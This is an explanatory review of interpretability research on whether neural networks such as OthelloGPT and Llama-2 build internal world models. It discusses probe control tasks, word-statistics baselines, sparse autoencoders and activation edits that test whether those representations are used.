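Whether a map forms also depends on the task. An agent trained in a single building with fixed coordinates memorized the shortest routes. It succeeded every time in that building but never in a new one. For agents with a depth camera, the decoding results depended on the measure. Floor plans decoded from an untrained agent's memory scored higher than those from a trained agent's on intersection over union (42.9% against 40.1%), but the trained agent's scored higher on a measure that gives equal weight to free and blocked cells (61.8% against 53.1%). Wijmans and colleagues suspect that maps form when the training problem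 has no easier solution, and an agent that can see the walls has less need to remember them. They also point out that such an agent might keep a sparser map, such as a network of connected places, and fill in the details by looking. A decoder trained to draw floor plans could easily miss a map of this kind.

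## What a successful probe does and does not show

Some of the walls in the blind agents' floor plans came from what the decoder had learned about buildings, and any probe can add learned information to its results in this way. A probe's accuracy also depends on how much can be predicted from the data without the network, and on which property the researcher chose to look for.

### When the probe does the work itself

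If a network's activations preserve its input, a large enough probe with enough examples can learn almost any labelling of that input. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure how much a probe's accuracy depends on this kind of learning. The paper uses probes that assign each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags, based on activations from ELMo, a recurrent language model.

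A control task keeps the same words and tags but makes the correct answers arbitrary. For each word in the vocabulary, the researcher draws one tag at random and uses it wherever the word occurs. Suppose the draw gives "run" the tag "adjective". A probe trained on the control task must then label "run" as an adjective in both "a morning run" and "they run", where the true tags are noun and verb. Nothing ELMo learned about grammar helps here, so the probe has to recognise the word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the gap between the two scores:

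selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the one with 1,000 hidden units memorised so many arbitrary tags that it could have got most of its real score by memorisation too, since many English words nearly always have the same part of speech. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and more than tripled the selectivity. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably increase selectivity.

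Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second, and 96.3% on an untrained network, so the second layer looked barely better than no training. But the probe's selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer, 26.0 on the first, and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word is harder to identify from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on what ELMo computed from context.

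*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for being unlike language, since no word ever changes its tag, and argues that the best solution to them is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new probing method scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. That gap would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations cannot encode the answers to a random task. Researchers rely on this assumption when they attribute the whole control score to the probe.

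The same recipe could mislead if applied to OthelloGPT. Suppose we assign a random label for square E3 to each of the 60 possible latest moves. If the activations encode the latest move in well-separated directions, a linear probe with 512 inputs could learn all 60 labels, and its selectivity would be close to zero. But memorising a label for each move could not explain 99% accuracy on real boards, because the latest move does not determine the board. A useful control has to rule out a shortcut that could solve the real task.

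*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) designs its controls this way. Its probes predict which hidden states from a language model's chain of reasoning will let the model solve a task when copied into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

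*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative that does not require tuning the probe for selectivity. It measures the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, and this measure penalizes complicated probes. Control tasks are still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents them as a baseline for probe accuracy.

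Comparing OthelloGPT's board probes with probes on an untrained network shows that the probes are not computing the board by themselves. The comparison does not measure how much could be recovered from a simpler summary of the training data, which is a bigger concern for language models.

### Latitude, longitude and dates in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world from Llama-2, a family of language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They fed in names such as "Columbia University" and saved the residual stream at the last token of each name. They then fitted a linear probe to predict the place's coordinates, or a date for people, artworks and news headlines. Since these targets are numbers, they used ridge regression, which chooses the weights W that minimise

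‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Each row of A holds the activations for one name, and Y holds the true values. The second term discourages large weights, and λ sets how strongly. Each probe's score is its R² on unseen names, which is the share of the variation in the true values that its predictions account for. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means predictions worse than that.

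| Names | Number | Target | R², Llama-2 7B | R², Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Coordinates | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the US | 29,997 | Coordinates | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Coordinates | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.56 | 0.75 |

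Probe accuracy rose through the first half of the model's layers and then levelled off. A probe with a hidden layer did little better than a linear one, so the information was already in linear form. Asking for the latitude and longitude in the prompt barely changed the results, but putting ten random tokens before the name made them worse.

Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or something more coherent that reflects the real world. They concluded that their evidence favoured the second, and that the models have the "basic ingredients of a world model". They did not claim to have found a model of how the world changes.

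They also raised a serious objection to their own result. Suppose Llama-2 represents only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A probe could then predict latitude with a formula such as

latitude = 46 × [in France] + 0 × [in Kenya] − 25 × [in Australia]

where each bracket is 1 if the place is in that country and 0 otherwise. Every French town would get latitude 46, and R² would be high. But the map would be in the probe, which had learned each country's position from the labels.

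To test this, they left one country at a time out of the probe's training data and predicted the locations of places in that country. For each place, the proximity error is the fraction of all places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own predicted position is. Random predictions give 0.5. For the 70B model, the average error was 0.07 when the training data included other places in the same country, and 0.16 when it did not. For New York boroughs, the error rose from 0.26 to 0.43, close to random. The probes tended to put an unseen country in the right direction but at the wrong distance.

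Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the probe found real geography. They point out that yes-or-no features for regions that cross borders could produce the same result.

### The same decoding from word statistics

Gurnee and Tegmark did not test how well their probes would do without a language model. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran that comparison on two of their datasets, the 39,585 places and the 37,539 historical figures. Barenholtz replaced Llama-2's activations with static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words it tends to occur with. Each name was represented by the average of its words' vectors, so no network processed it and word order was lost. Barenholtz kept the original study's decoder and its split between training and test names.

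With three standard sets of static embeddings, R² was 0.50–0.59 for coordinates and 0.42–0.57 for year of death. Gurnee and Tegmark had reported 0.88–0.91 and 0.79–0.84, respectively, for Llama-2. Word statistics alone therefore account for at least half of the R² in each case.

The vectors contain this information because texts about nearby places share vocabulary, and some theories derive the shape of such maps from word statistics alone. Barenholtz looked for the words whose vectors are most similar to those of place names in each direction. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", names of western places to American universities such as "ucla" and "purdue", and names of southern places to "dengue" and "mozambican". A linear probe can add up thousands of such hints to estimate a place's coordinates, even though no single word specifies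 them.

Static embeddings also reproduced much of the evidence that language models represent pain and emotion. The embeddings separated sentences about pain from matched controls with an AUROC of 0.85–0.88, compared with 0.91–1.00 for 25 language models. They also identified emotions in stories whose writer had been told never to name them. A story that never uses the word "desperate" can still contain other words that usually accompany desperation.

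This objection is much weaker against OthelloGPT. An average of the vectors for the moves played so far would show which squares are occupied, but it would discard the order of the moves, and the colours of the discs depend on that order.

### Sorting by country and ordering within it

The language models still did considerably better than the averaged word vectors. Barenholtz recorded activations from Llama-2-7B and from Pythia-2.8B, a smaller open model, and reproduced Gurnee and Tegmark's scores for Llama-2 almost exactly. Averaging the models' own input vectors over all the tokens in a name gave only 0.52–0.60, so most of the extra accuracy came from later processing rather than from seeing every part of the name.

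Barenholtz then found that the gain was mostly better sorting into countries and centuries. R² can be very high without any finer knowledge. The death years have a standard deviation of about 450 years, whereas years spread evenly over a single century have a standard deviation of 29. Someone who knew only the century of each death would therefore leave (29/450)², or about 0.4%, of the variation unexplained, for an R² of 0.996. Similarly, predicting that each place is at the average position for its country would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the language models scored.

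Barenholtz measured the finer ordering by subtracting each group's average from both the predictions and the true values, then calculating the correlation r between the remainders. A predictor scores 0 on this measure if it uses only group membership.

Averaged word vectors also do not identify which person or place a name refers to. Barenholtz therefore added static vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own vector based on the words around links to it. The table covers only names that have such a vector. In cells with two numbers, the first is for latitude and the second for longitude.

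| Source of the probe's input | Coordinates, R² | Order within country, r | Median error | Year of death, R² | Order within century, r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 0.14 |
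| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km | 0.82 | 0.12 |

The article vectors matched Pythia's R² on coordinates and Llama-2's on year of death. No source ordered people within a century to any useful degree, so none of these probes found a detailed timeline.

Although the article vectors matched Pythia's R² on coordinates, Pythia's median error was half as large. R² depends on squared errors, so a few places predicted on the wrong continent can offset many accurate predictions. The article vectors also had the advantage that each was already tied to the right person or place, which a language model has to infer from the name, and that they were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the place names. Barenholtz therefore treats them as proof that fixed word associations can support this much decoding, not as a fair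 competitor to a language model.

A harder test held out a whole continent at a time. Probes on every source then predicted coordinates worse than a constant guess, with R² below zero. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes had done better on unseen countries, but their training data still included neighbouring countries. Failing the continent test does not rule out a map. A network that represented places as points on a globe could also fail, because longitude is not a linear function of position on a sphere. When Barenholtz held out whole periods of history instead, R² was 0.19 for Llama-2, 0.11 for Pythia, and negative for all the static vectors tested.

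Barenholtz concludes that decoding accuracy, even on new names, cannot by itself distinguish a representation of the world from word associations. Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack world models. Llama-2 kept a clear advantage on places, and the largest version in the comparison had 7 billion parameters, so bigger models may have more detailed maps. The reanalysis also does not affect the evidence from interventions, which test whether a network uses the information a probe can read. Barenholtz recommends running static embeddings on the same items in every such study, and reporting both the kind and the size of the network's advantage.

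Li, Viégas and Wattenberg wanted more work done before anyone called these maps *learned*, and the comparison does some of it. The coarse layout of countries and centuries does not justify the term, because a linear probe can recover much of it from word statistics. Llama-2's greater precision is a better candidate for the term.

### Checking for a second copy

A probe may also find only part of what a network holds. If OthelloGPT stored the board in two places, an experimenter could edit the copy the probe reads while later layers kept using the other. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* checks for this by removing the directions a probe uses and training a new probe on what remains.

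The two directions that the probe uses for a square, such as "mine minus empty" and "yours minus empty", span a plane in the 512-dimensional residual stream. If q₁ and q₂ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 in that plane, we can remove it from an activation vector x by computing

x′ = x − (q₁·x) q₁ − (q₂·x) q₂

The old probe now gives all three labels the same score, while a new one trained on x′ for the same 50,000 games can pick up any remaining trace of the square's contents. The new probe's accuracy is 33%, lower than the roughly 47% it would get by always predicting "empty". It seems to have had no constant term, which would explain why it could not learn to do that.

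*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* concludes that the representation is unique, but the test cannot detect every kind of duplicate. Suppose two coordinates of the residual stream both contain m, which is +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours. They form the vector (m, m), which is m times the direction (1, 1). A probe that weights both coordinates equally reads that direction, and removing that direction leaves (0, 0). Two exact copies would therefore look like one, and the test would reveal the second only if the first probe had given it little or no weight.

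The result shows that, at this layer and position, two directions hold nearly everything a linear probe can read about a square, which is useful for editing the model's representation of the board. It doesn't rule out a nonlinear copy, or information at earlier positions that attention could use to rebuild the board.

A similar test of geography in Llama-2 gave a very different result. Barenholtz removed everything in the activations linearly predictable from a place's country and fitted a new probe. Overall R² fell to 0.01 or less, as expected, but the new probe ordered places within countries better than the old one had, with r rising from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. The old probe had apparently been fitted mainly to differences between countries, which account for most of the variation, and so captured differences within countries poorly.

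Static embeddings also contain some of that finer ordering. When Barenholtz removed the part predictable from those embeddings, r fell to 0.46 and 0.39. The remaining correlation is the strongest sign in the reanalysis that Llama-2 has a map more detailed than a list of countries.

### Searching for board features without labels

In all of these tests, a researcher first chooses a property to look for, and a poor choice can hide a simple representation. OthelloGPT's representation of the board looked nonlinear until Nanda and colleagues labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours", from the perspective of the player to move, instead of "black" and "white".

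Researchers can partly remedy this by leaving open the form in which the network encodes a property, though they must still choose which property to look for. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) does this with Gurnee and Tegmark's data on Llama-2-7B. Instead of predicting a release year directly, the probe looks for smooth functions of the year that can be read linearly from the activations. Applied to 29,503 songs, books and films, it recovers a curve in activation space along which works are arranged by date.

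Sparse autoencoders train without labels, so they do not require even that decision. OthelloGPT is a good place to test them because supervised probes have already established what they should find. An early attempt in 2024 used a separately trained, less accurate version of OthelloGPT, in which linear probes could reliably detect 180 of the 192 combinations of square and label. The autoencoder's 1,024 features included good detectors (AUROC above 0.9) for only 9 of those 180, all for empty squares, which are easy to detect. Changing the layer and the autoencoder's design raised the count to 33.

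The training objective helps explain the shortfall. Suppose two perpendicular features of strength 1, "E3 is mine" and "F3 is mine", often occur together. If the autoencoder represents them separately, a penalty on total feature strength comes to 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature for the combination points along the diagonal between them and needs a strength of only √2, or about 1.41. The penalty can therefore push the autoencoder to learn common patterns of discs instead of individual squares. The method also assumes that few features are active at once, which suits Othello poorly because each of the 64 squares has a state at every move.

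Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, built a benchmark that allows for such patterns. They trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders on each of two networks, OthelloGPT and a similar one trained on chess games, and scored them in two ways. Coverage is the F1 score of the single feature that best detects a given fact about the board, such as "there is a knight on F3", averaged over all the facts. For board reconstruction, they used every feature that is at least 95% reliable as a sign of some fact, and predicted that fact whenever any of its features was active.

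Coverage can be low even when reconstruction is perfect. Suppose a disc on E3 is mine in 100 positions, and five features each detect a different 20 of them without false alarms. Each feature has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, so its F1 score is 2 × 1 × 0.2 / 1.2, or about 0.33, which is also the coverage score for this fact. Together, the five features find all 100 positions, so the reconstruction is perfect.

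| Measure | Autoencoder, untrained network | Best autoencoder, trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The autoencoders had therefore captured most of the board, but spread it over features that rarely matched single squares. The low scores on untrained networks indicate that the board information came from training. Some features also responded to patterns that a square-by-square probe does not test for. One chess feature detected a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board, and another detected moves that escape a diagonal check by creating a pin. Many others tracked only surface properties, such as the presence of a particular token.

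These scores still depend on labels. Karvonen and colleagues used 1,000 labelled games to find which features reliably indicated which facts, so the 0.95 does not mean that someone who didn't know Othello could have discovered the board. On the benchmark, autoencoders with 8,192 features recovered more of the board than those with 4,096, although the two sizes looked equally good on standard measures of sparsity and fidelity.

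Researchers disagree about how much weight to give the remaining gap. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) compares the two methods on OthelloGPT and favours autoencoders, arguing that they separate features that combine, while linear probes mainly detect whatever helps with classification. Probes are still better at recovering the board itself. In November 2026, *From States to Dynamics* compared eight types of autoencoder on OthelloGPT, using models released by Karvonen and colleagues for five of them. All eight had roughly the same sparsity, with about 220 of 8,192 features active. Reconstruction scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.94, so the choice of autoencoder mattered a lot, but even the best did not improve on the 2024 result.

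In a board game, a researcher can measure what an autoencoder has missed. Karvonen and colleagues note that finding comparable measures for natural language remains a major challenge. Without a list of the features a language model should contain, a researcher could miss a large part of its world model without knowing it.

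## Editing the internal state to test whether the network uses it

A probe can read the board from inside OthelloGPT almost perfectly, but the network's later layers might not use it. To test this, researchers edit the board inside the network without changing the list of moves it receives. If the later layers compute legal moves from the encoded board, the predictions should change to the moves that are legal on the edited board, which an ordinary Othello program can work out.

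Suppose C3 is empty, the opponent has a disc on D3, and the player to move has one on E3. Playing C3 is legal because it encloses the disc on D3. We change the activations until the probe classifies D3 as "mine". The row then has no disc to enclose, so the network should stop predicting C3 unless another line makes it legal.

### Two ways to edit OthelloGPT's board

Li and colleagues made their edits with the nonlinear probe. They kept the trained probe's weights fixed and adjusted the activations:

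x′ ← x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here x is the residual stream at the latest move, p(x) is the probe's reading, B′ is the edited board, L penalizes mismatch between p(x) and B′, and α sets the size of each step. Repeated steps move the activations until the probe reads B′.

The edit has to be made at several layers, because later layers can rebuild the original board from the activations at earlier moves. In one case, Li and colleagues flipped the disc on C4 at only the fifth layer, and the probe at the sixth layer read the original colour again. They got the best results by repeating the edit at every layer from the fourth to the eighth.

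To score an edit, they counted the legal moves on the edited board, N, and took the network's N most probable moves. The error is the number of illegal moves in that set plus the number of legal moves missing from it. Each illegal move takes the place of a legal one, so every mistake adds 2 to the error. Over 1,000 boards that can arise in legal play, the average error was 2.68 without an edit and 0.12 with one, so the edited network must have got every move right on at least 94% of the boards.

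Another 1,000 boards could never arise in legal play, so the network cannot have learned their legal moves from games that reached them. On these boards, the error fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Small groups of discs may still have been familiar, but the network had to combine them correctly in an unfamiliar position.

Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient steps with a single addition at each layer:

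x′ ← x + α d

The vector d is the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square. Flipping a disc this way reduced the error from 2.72 to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for gradient edits. Erasing discs by adding the "empty" direction also worked about as well as gradient edits. The simpler method gives stronger evidence about how the network represents the board, because it can only move the activations along one direction fixed in advance, whereas a gradient search can adjust all 512 numbers in any way that produces the desired probe output.

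The network also uses some information about changes to the board. Nanda and colleagues chose a disc that the latest move had flipped and subtracted the probe's direction for "flipped" from the network's internal state. The network's error, measured against the board with that disc unflipped, fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

Edits can also show which squares matter for a given move. Li and colleagues edited each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of the network's top move fell. In the network trained on random legal games, the squares with large effects were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned some strategy.

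Even when editing the board changes a network's predictions, the network may also have other ways to reach them. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer where a probe could read the whole board with the earliest layer where the top predictions were all legal. From about move 30, the predictions sometimes became legal at an earlier layer than the one where the board could be read, and this became more common as the game went on. Late in a game most empty squares may be legal, so a simpler rule could be enough. Yet board edits still worked on 1,000 late positions, which suggests that the network combines the board with other computations.

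### Controls for size and side effects

A large enough change to the activations will alter almost any network's output, so an edit needs to be compared with a control change of the same size. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, ran this control on a 12-layer transformer trained on 94 million online chess games. They found the square the network rated as its most likely next output, and subtracted the linear probe's direction for the piece on that square from the activations. They measured how much probability the network gave to continuations that would be legal without that piece.

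Without an edit, the network put 99.7% of its probability on continuations that were legal on the original board, but only 41% on continuations that were legal with the piece removed. The probe edit raised the second figure to 88.8%. It also changed the network's top choice in 99.95% of cases, whereas a random vector of the same length changed it in 1.25%. Directions derived from sparse autoencoders had almost no effect, leaving the second figure at about 41%.

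These scores come from 498,058 edits, plus 403,848 for the sparse autoencoders, but an edit could score well merely by suppressing the network's most probable square, since most of its other options are legal anyway. One example provides stronger evidence against this explanation. After White's pawn moved to e4 and Black's to d5, the network assigned a 75.8% probability to capturing on d5. Davis and colleagues edited the internal state to place Black's pawns on d7 and e5 instead of d5 and e7, which leaves White's e4 pawn with no legal move, but they did not edit e4 itself. The network then assigned 76% to moving the d2 pawn and almost nothing to moving the e4 pawn.

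In another test, adding the network's own activations from six tokens later in the same game reduced the legal share to 55% on the original board. The share was only 62% on the later board. Activations that are normal in one position can therefore cause damage in another. However, this edit added the later state without removing the earlier one, so it may have produced a mixture of two boards.

The probe edits worked when they were half as long as the normalised activation vector. Much smaller edits did little, and edits more than ten times as strong made the network output nonsense. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, found that edit strength should fall exponentially as the input gets longer.

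In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) object to using probes for edits because a separately trained classifier may not match the geometry that the model uses for its predictions. Their method instead edits the internal state by following the gradient of the model's output, making a target continuation more likely and the original one less likely. It was more reliable than earlier methods on two language benchmarks, but it would be a poor test for a world model, because an edit that directly raised the probability of certain Othello moves could succeed even if the network did not represent a board.

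### Readable states that resist editing

The OthelloGPT result depends on the rules of Othello. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained the same architecture on the standard game and three simpler ones, which change one or both of two rules. In the "adjacent" games, players may place a disc next to any disc of their own, and in the games without flips, discs never change colour.

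They compared three kinds of edit. The first moves the activations along the linear probe's directions, and the second follows a nonlinear probe's gradient. Both resemble edits already described. The third uses an inverse map, a small network that produces a complete activation vector from a board. This vector then replaces the original at one layer.

Each edit flips one disc, and its score depends only on squares whose legality should change:

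edit index = (distance to original answer − distance to edited answer) / (sum of the two distances)

The index is +1 if the prediction matches the edited board and −1 if it matches the original. A separate score covers the whole output, so it detects side effects. The probe column below gives the share of a simple baseline's errors that the linear probe eliminates.

| Game | Linear probe | Linear edit | Gradient edit | Inverse map |
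|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent, with flips | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent, no flips | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard, no flips | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

The board that probes could read most accurately was the hardest to edit. In standard Othello without flips, every game fills the same checkerboard pattern, so a disc's colour follows from its square. A probe can therefore read the colour perfectly even from an untrained network, and the trained network need not represent it separately. Editing also failed in the adjacent game without flips, which is more surprising because legal moves there do depend on colour. An inverse map fitted to a single move number did work, with an index of +0.86. The information was therefore usable, but no single map or probe direction could control it throughout the game.

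An edit can also succeed without revealing how the network works. Brodjian and colleagues trained another network on Rayworld, in which two discs drift across a flat area and the network receives only a row of 128 brightness values at each step. They tried to move one disc by editing its coordinates. After a linear edit, the probe read the new position exactly, but the predicted image did not change to match. The inverse map, given the same coordinates, scored +0.59.

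This does not mean that the network stores coordinates. Brodjian and colleagues decoded the intermediate layers and found a rough version of the next image forming partway through the network. The inverse map worked from about the same point and appears to write part of that image directly. To encourage the network to represent positions, they trained a version with eight brightness values to predict the next image from changing viewpoints, without telling it the viewpoint in advance. Linear edits of the coordinates then improved from +0.21 to +0.55, and gradient edits from −0.07 to +0.42.

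### Following a curve instead of a straight line

Adding a direction to the activations moves them in a straight line, which may pass through regions the network never reaches by itself. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) instead tests moving them along the curve, or manifold, on which they normally lie.

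In one task, Llama 3.1 8B answered questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average activations for the seven answers form a loop in the order of the week. If the loop were a perfect circle, Tuesday and Friday would be about 154 degrees apart, and the midpoint of a straight line between them would lie at only 22% of the radius from the centre. An edit along that line passes through a region where no day has its activations, while an edit along the loop passes Wednesday and Thursday.

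Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through the averages, replaced the model's activations with 50 points along the curve and 50 along a straight line, and recorded the answer probabilities. Along the curve, the probability moved from one day to the next, while along the line it jumped between days that are not adjacent. They also measured how far the outputs strayed from those the model normally produces, and added up the distance along each path. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 on the curve and 0.93 on the line. Across the four tasks (weekdays, months, letters and ages), the line's total was on average 2.8 times the curve's.

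They also worked backwards, searching for activations that would make the output move smoothly through the days. The paths they found followed the fitted curve much more closely than a straight line did (R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays). This makes it less likely that the curve is only a convenient way to plot the data.

The same problem affected an explicit world model trained to predict images of a car in a valley. Edits along a straight line between two positions produced blurred images and then a sudden jump, while edits along the curve moved the car smoothly uphill. The straight-line edits of OthelloGPT probably avoid this problem because a disc has no state halfway between "mine" and "yours". For a position, date or speed, the intermediate values matter, so a failed straight-line edit is weak evidence that the network does not use the variable.

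### A map that the prompt creates

Wurgaft and colleagues also steered a model around a grid that it had learned entirely from its prompt. This experiment builds on Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, who placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird", at random on a 4 × 4 grid. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a list of the words visited by a random walk between neighbouring squares. They kept the model's weights fixed and did not mention a grid in the prompt.

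Park and colleagues averaged each word's activations over the latest 50 tokens. With a short prompt, the averages reflected the words' ordinary meanings. With a long one, a two-dimensional projection of the averages at a late layer looked like the grid. To measure the change, they computed the Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average vector for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. The energy falls as neighbouring words move closer together. It would also fall if all the words collapsed to one point, but rescaling the vectors to prevent this gave similar results. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model rapidly improved at assigning probability to valid next words.

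The model might only have remembered which words had appeared next to each other. With n words, the chance of having seen the current one in l random draws is 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ, which is 64% after 50 draws from 50 words. The model's accuracy rose slowly at first and then quickly, which does not fit this formula. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) tests for memorisation more directly. Each square of a hidden grid could produce any of four words, and the experiment initially withheld some pairs of words that neighbouring squares could produce. The model could not have copied these pairs, but it still predicted them when they appeared later, so it had used the grid.

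New structure in a model's activations does not necessarily replace the old. When Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the two main directions of variation in the activations still showed the usual order. The scrambled ring appeared in the next two directions, and with enough context the model still predicted neighbours in that ring well.

### When models fail to use the map

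Lepori, Linzen and colleagues reported in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (February 2026) that such a map often has little effect outside the walk that produced it. They call a representation inert in a given context if it is readable but has no causal effect on the response.

The first test used three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B, with 1,000 random assignments of words for each condition. In one condition, the walk began the model's own reply, and the model only had to continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to reply with a valid next word. The models did well in the first condition and poorly in the second, although their activations reflected the grid about equally well in both. A few formatting tokens between the walk and the answer were enough to cause the difference.

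In the second test, the walk was followed by several pairs of words related by a rule, such as "move two squares down", and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. Accuracy on 4 × 4 grids was about 40%. When Lepori and colleagues stated the coordinates of each word explicitly, some models exceeded 75%, so these models could work out the rule once they had the words' positions.

Even the 40% may overstate how much the models used the map. Only eight words on a 4 × 4 grid have another word two squares below them, and the prompt gave six of those pairs as examples. Those six pairs contain 12 of the 16 words, and the question contains a 13th. A model that ruled out those 13 could guess among the other three and be right 33% of the time without knowing the grid.

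Lepori and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5, all released in 2025, which write out their reasoning before answering. Some did fairly well when the words were arranged in a line, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models were almost perfect when the prompt described the grid. Because these models' activations are not public, the experiment cannot show whether they had a map but didn't use it, or had no map. Newer models may do better.

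In September 2026, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues showed in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* that a better prompt can partly overcome this failure. They placed names of fruit on a grid and asked for the fruit two squares to the right. Before the question, they added up to 32 worked examples, each with its own walk, pairs and answer. The fruits changed places from one example to the next, so the model could not copy an answer. Accuracy rose on nine models from seven families, though the gains shrank as the number of examples grew.

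A linear probe predicted which fruits were neighbours about equally well with and without the examples, so the examples did not make the map clearer. But a probe trained on activations from prompts with examples failed on activations from prompts without them, so the map had moved to different directions. Matsutani and colleagues also report that the activations shifted almost at right angles to the original map. This adds little to the evidence from the probes, because even a random vector in 2,560 dimensions typically makes an angle of about 88 degrees with any given plane.

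To test whether the models used the map, Matsutani and colleagues erased its directions, retrained the probe to find what remained, and repeated this 20 times. As a control, they removed equally large components in random directions. Erasing the map reduced the probability of the correct answer more than the control did, and the gap was wider when the prompt included worked examples. Matsutani and colleagues say the models still used the map only partly, and acknowledge that the examples may also have taught shortcuts such as eliminating candidates. Lepori and colleagues' finding therefore holds for the plain prompt, but it does not establish a fixed limit on what the models can do with a map.

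### Which representations a large model can report and reason with

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers found a similar division among the concepts that large models represent. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a small part of Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations has most of the influence on what the model can report about its own processing. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's shorter account for general readers, begins with the comparable part of human brain activity, which people can describe, control and use in deliberate reasoning.

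The researchers identified this part with the Jacobian lens. They calculated how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the final layer, at the same position and all later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(layer, t), for t′ ≥ t

Combining J with the model's output map gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Activity along a token's direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that token at some point. The study calls combinations of a few such directions (usually no more than 25) the J-space. These combinations account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

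In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. When they replaced the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model answered "rugby". They then took fuller representations of many concepts and split each into two parts, one inside the J-space, which held only 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. With both parts scaled to the same size, swapping the J-space part brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5% of trials, and in none when the researchers also prevented the change from reaching the J-space.

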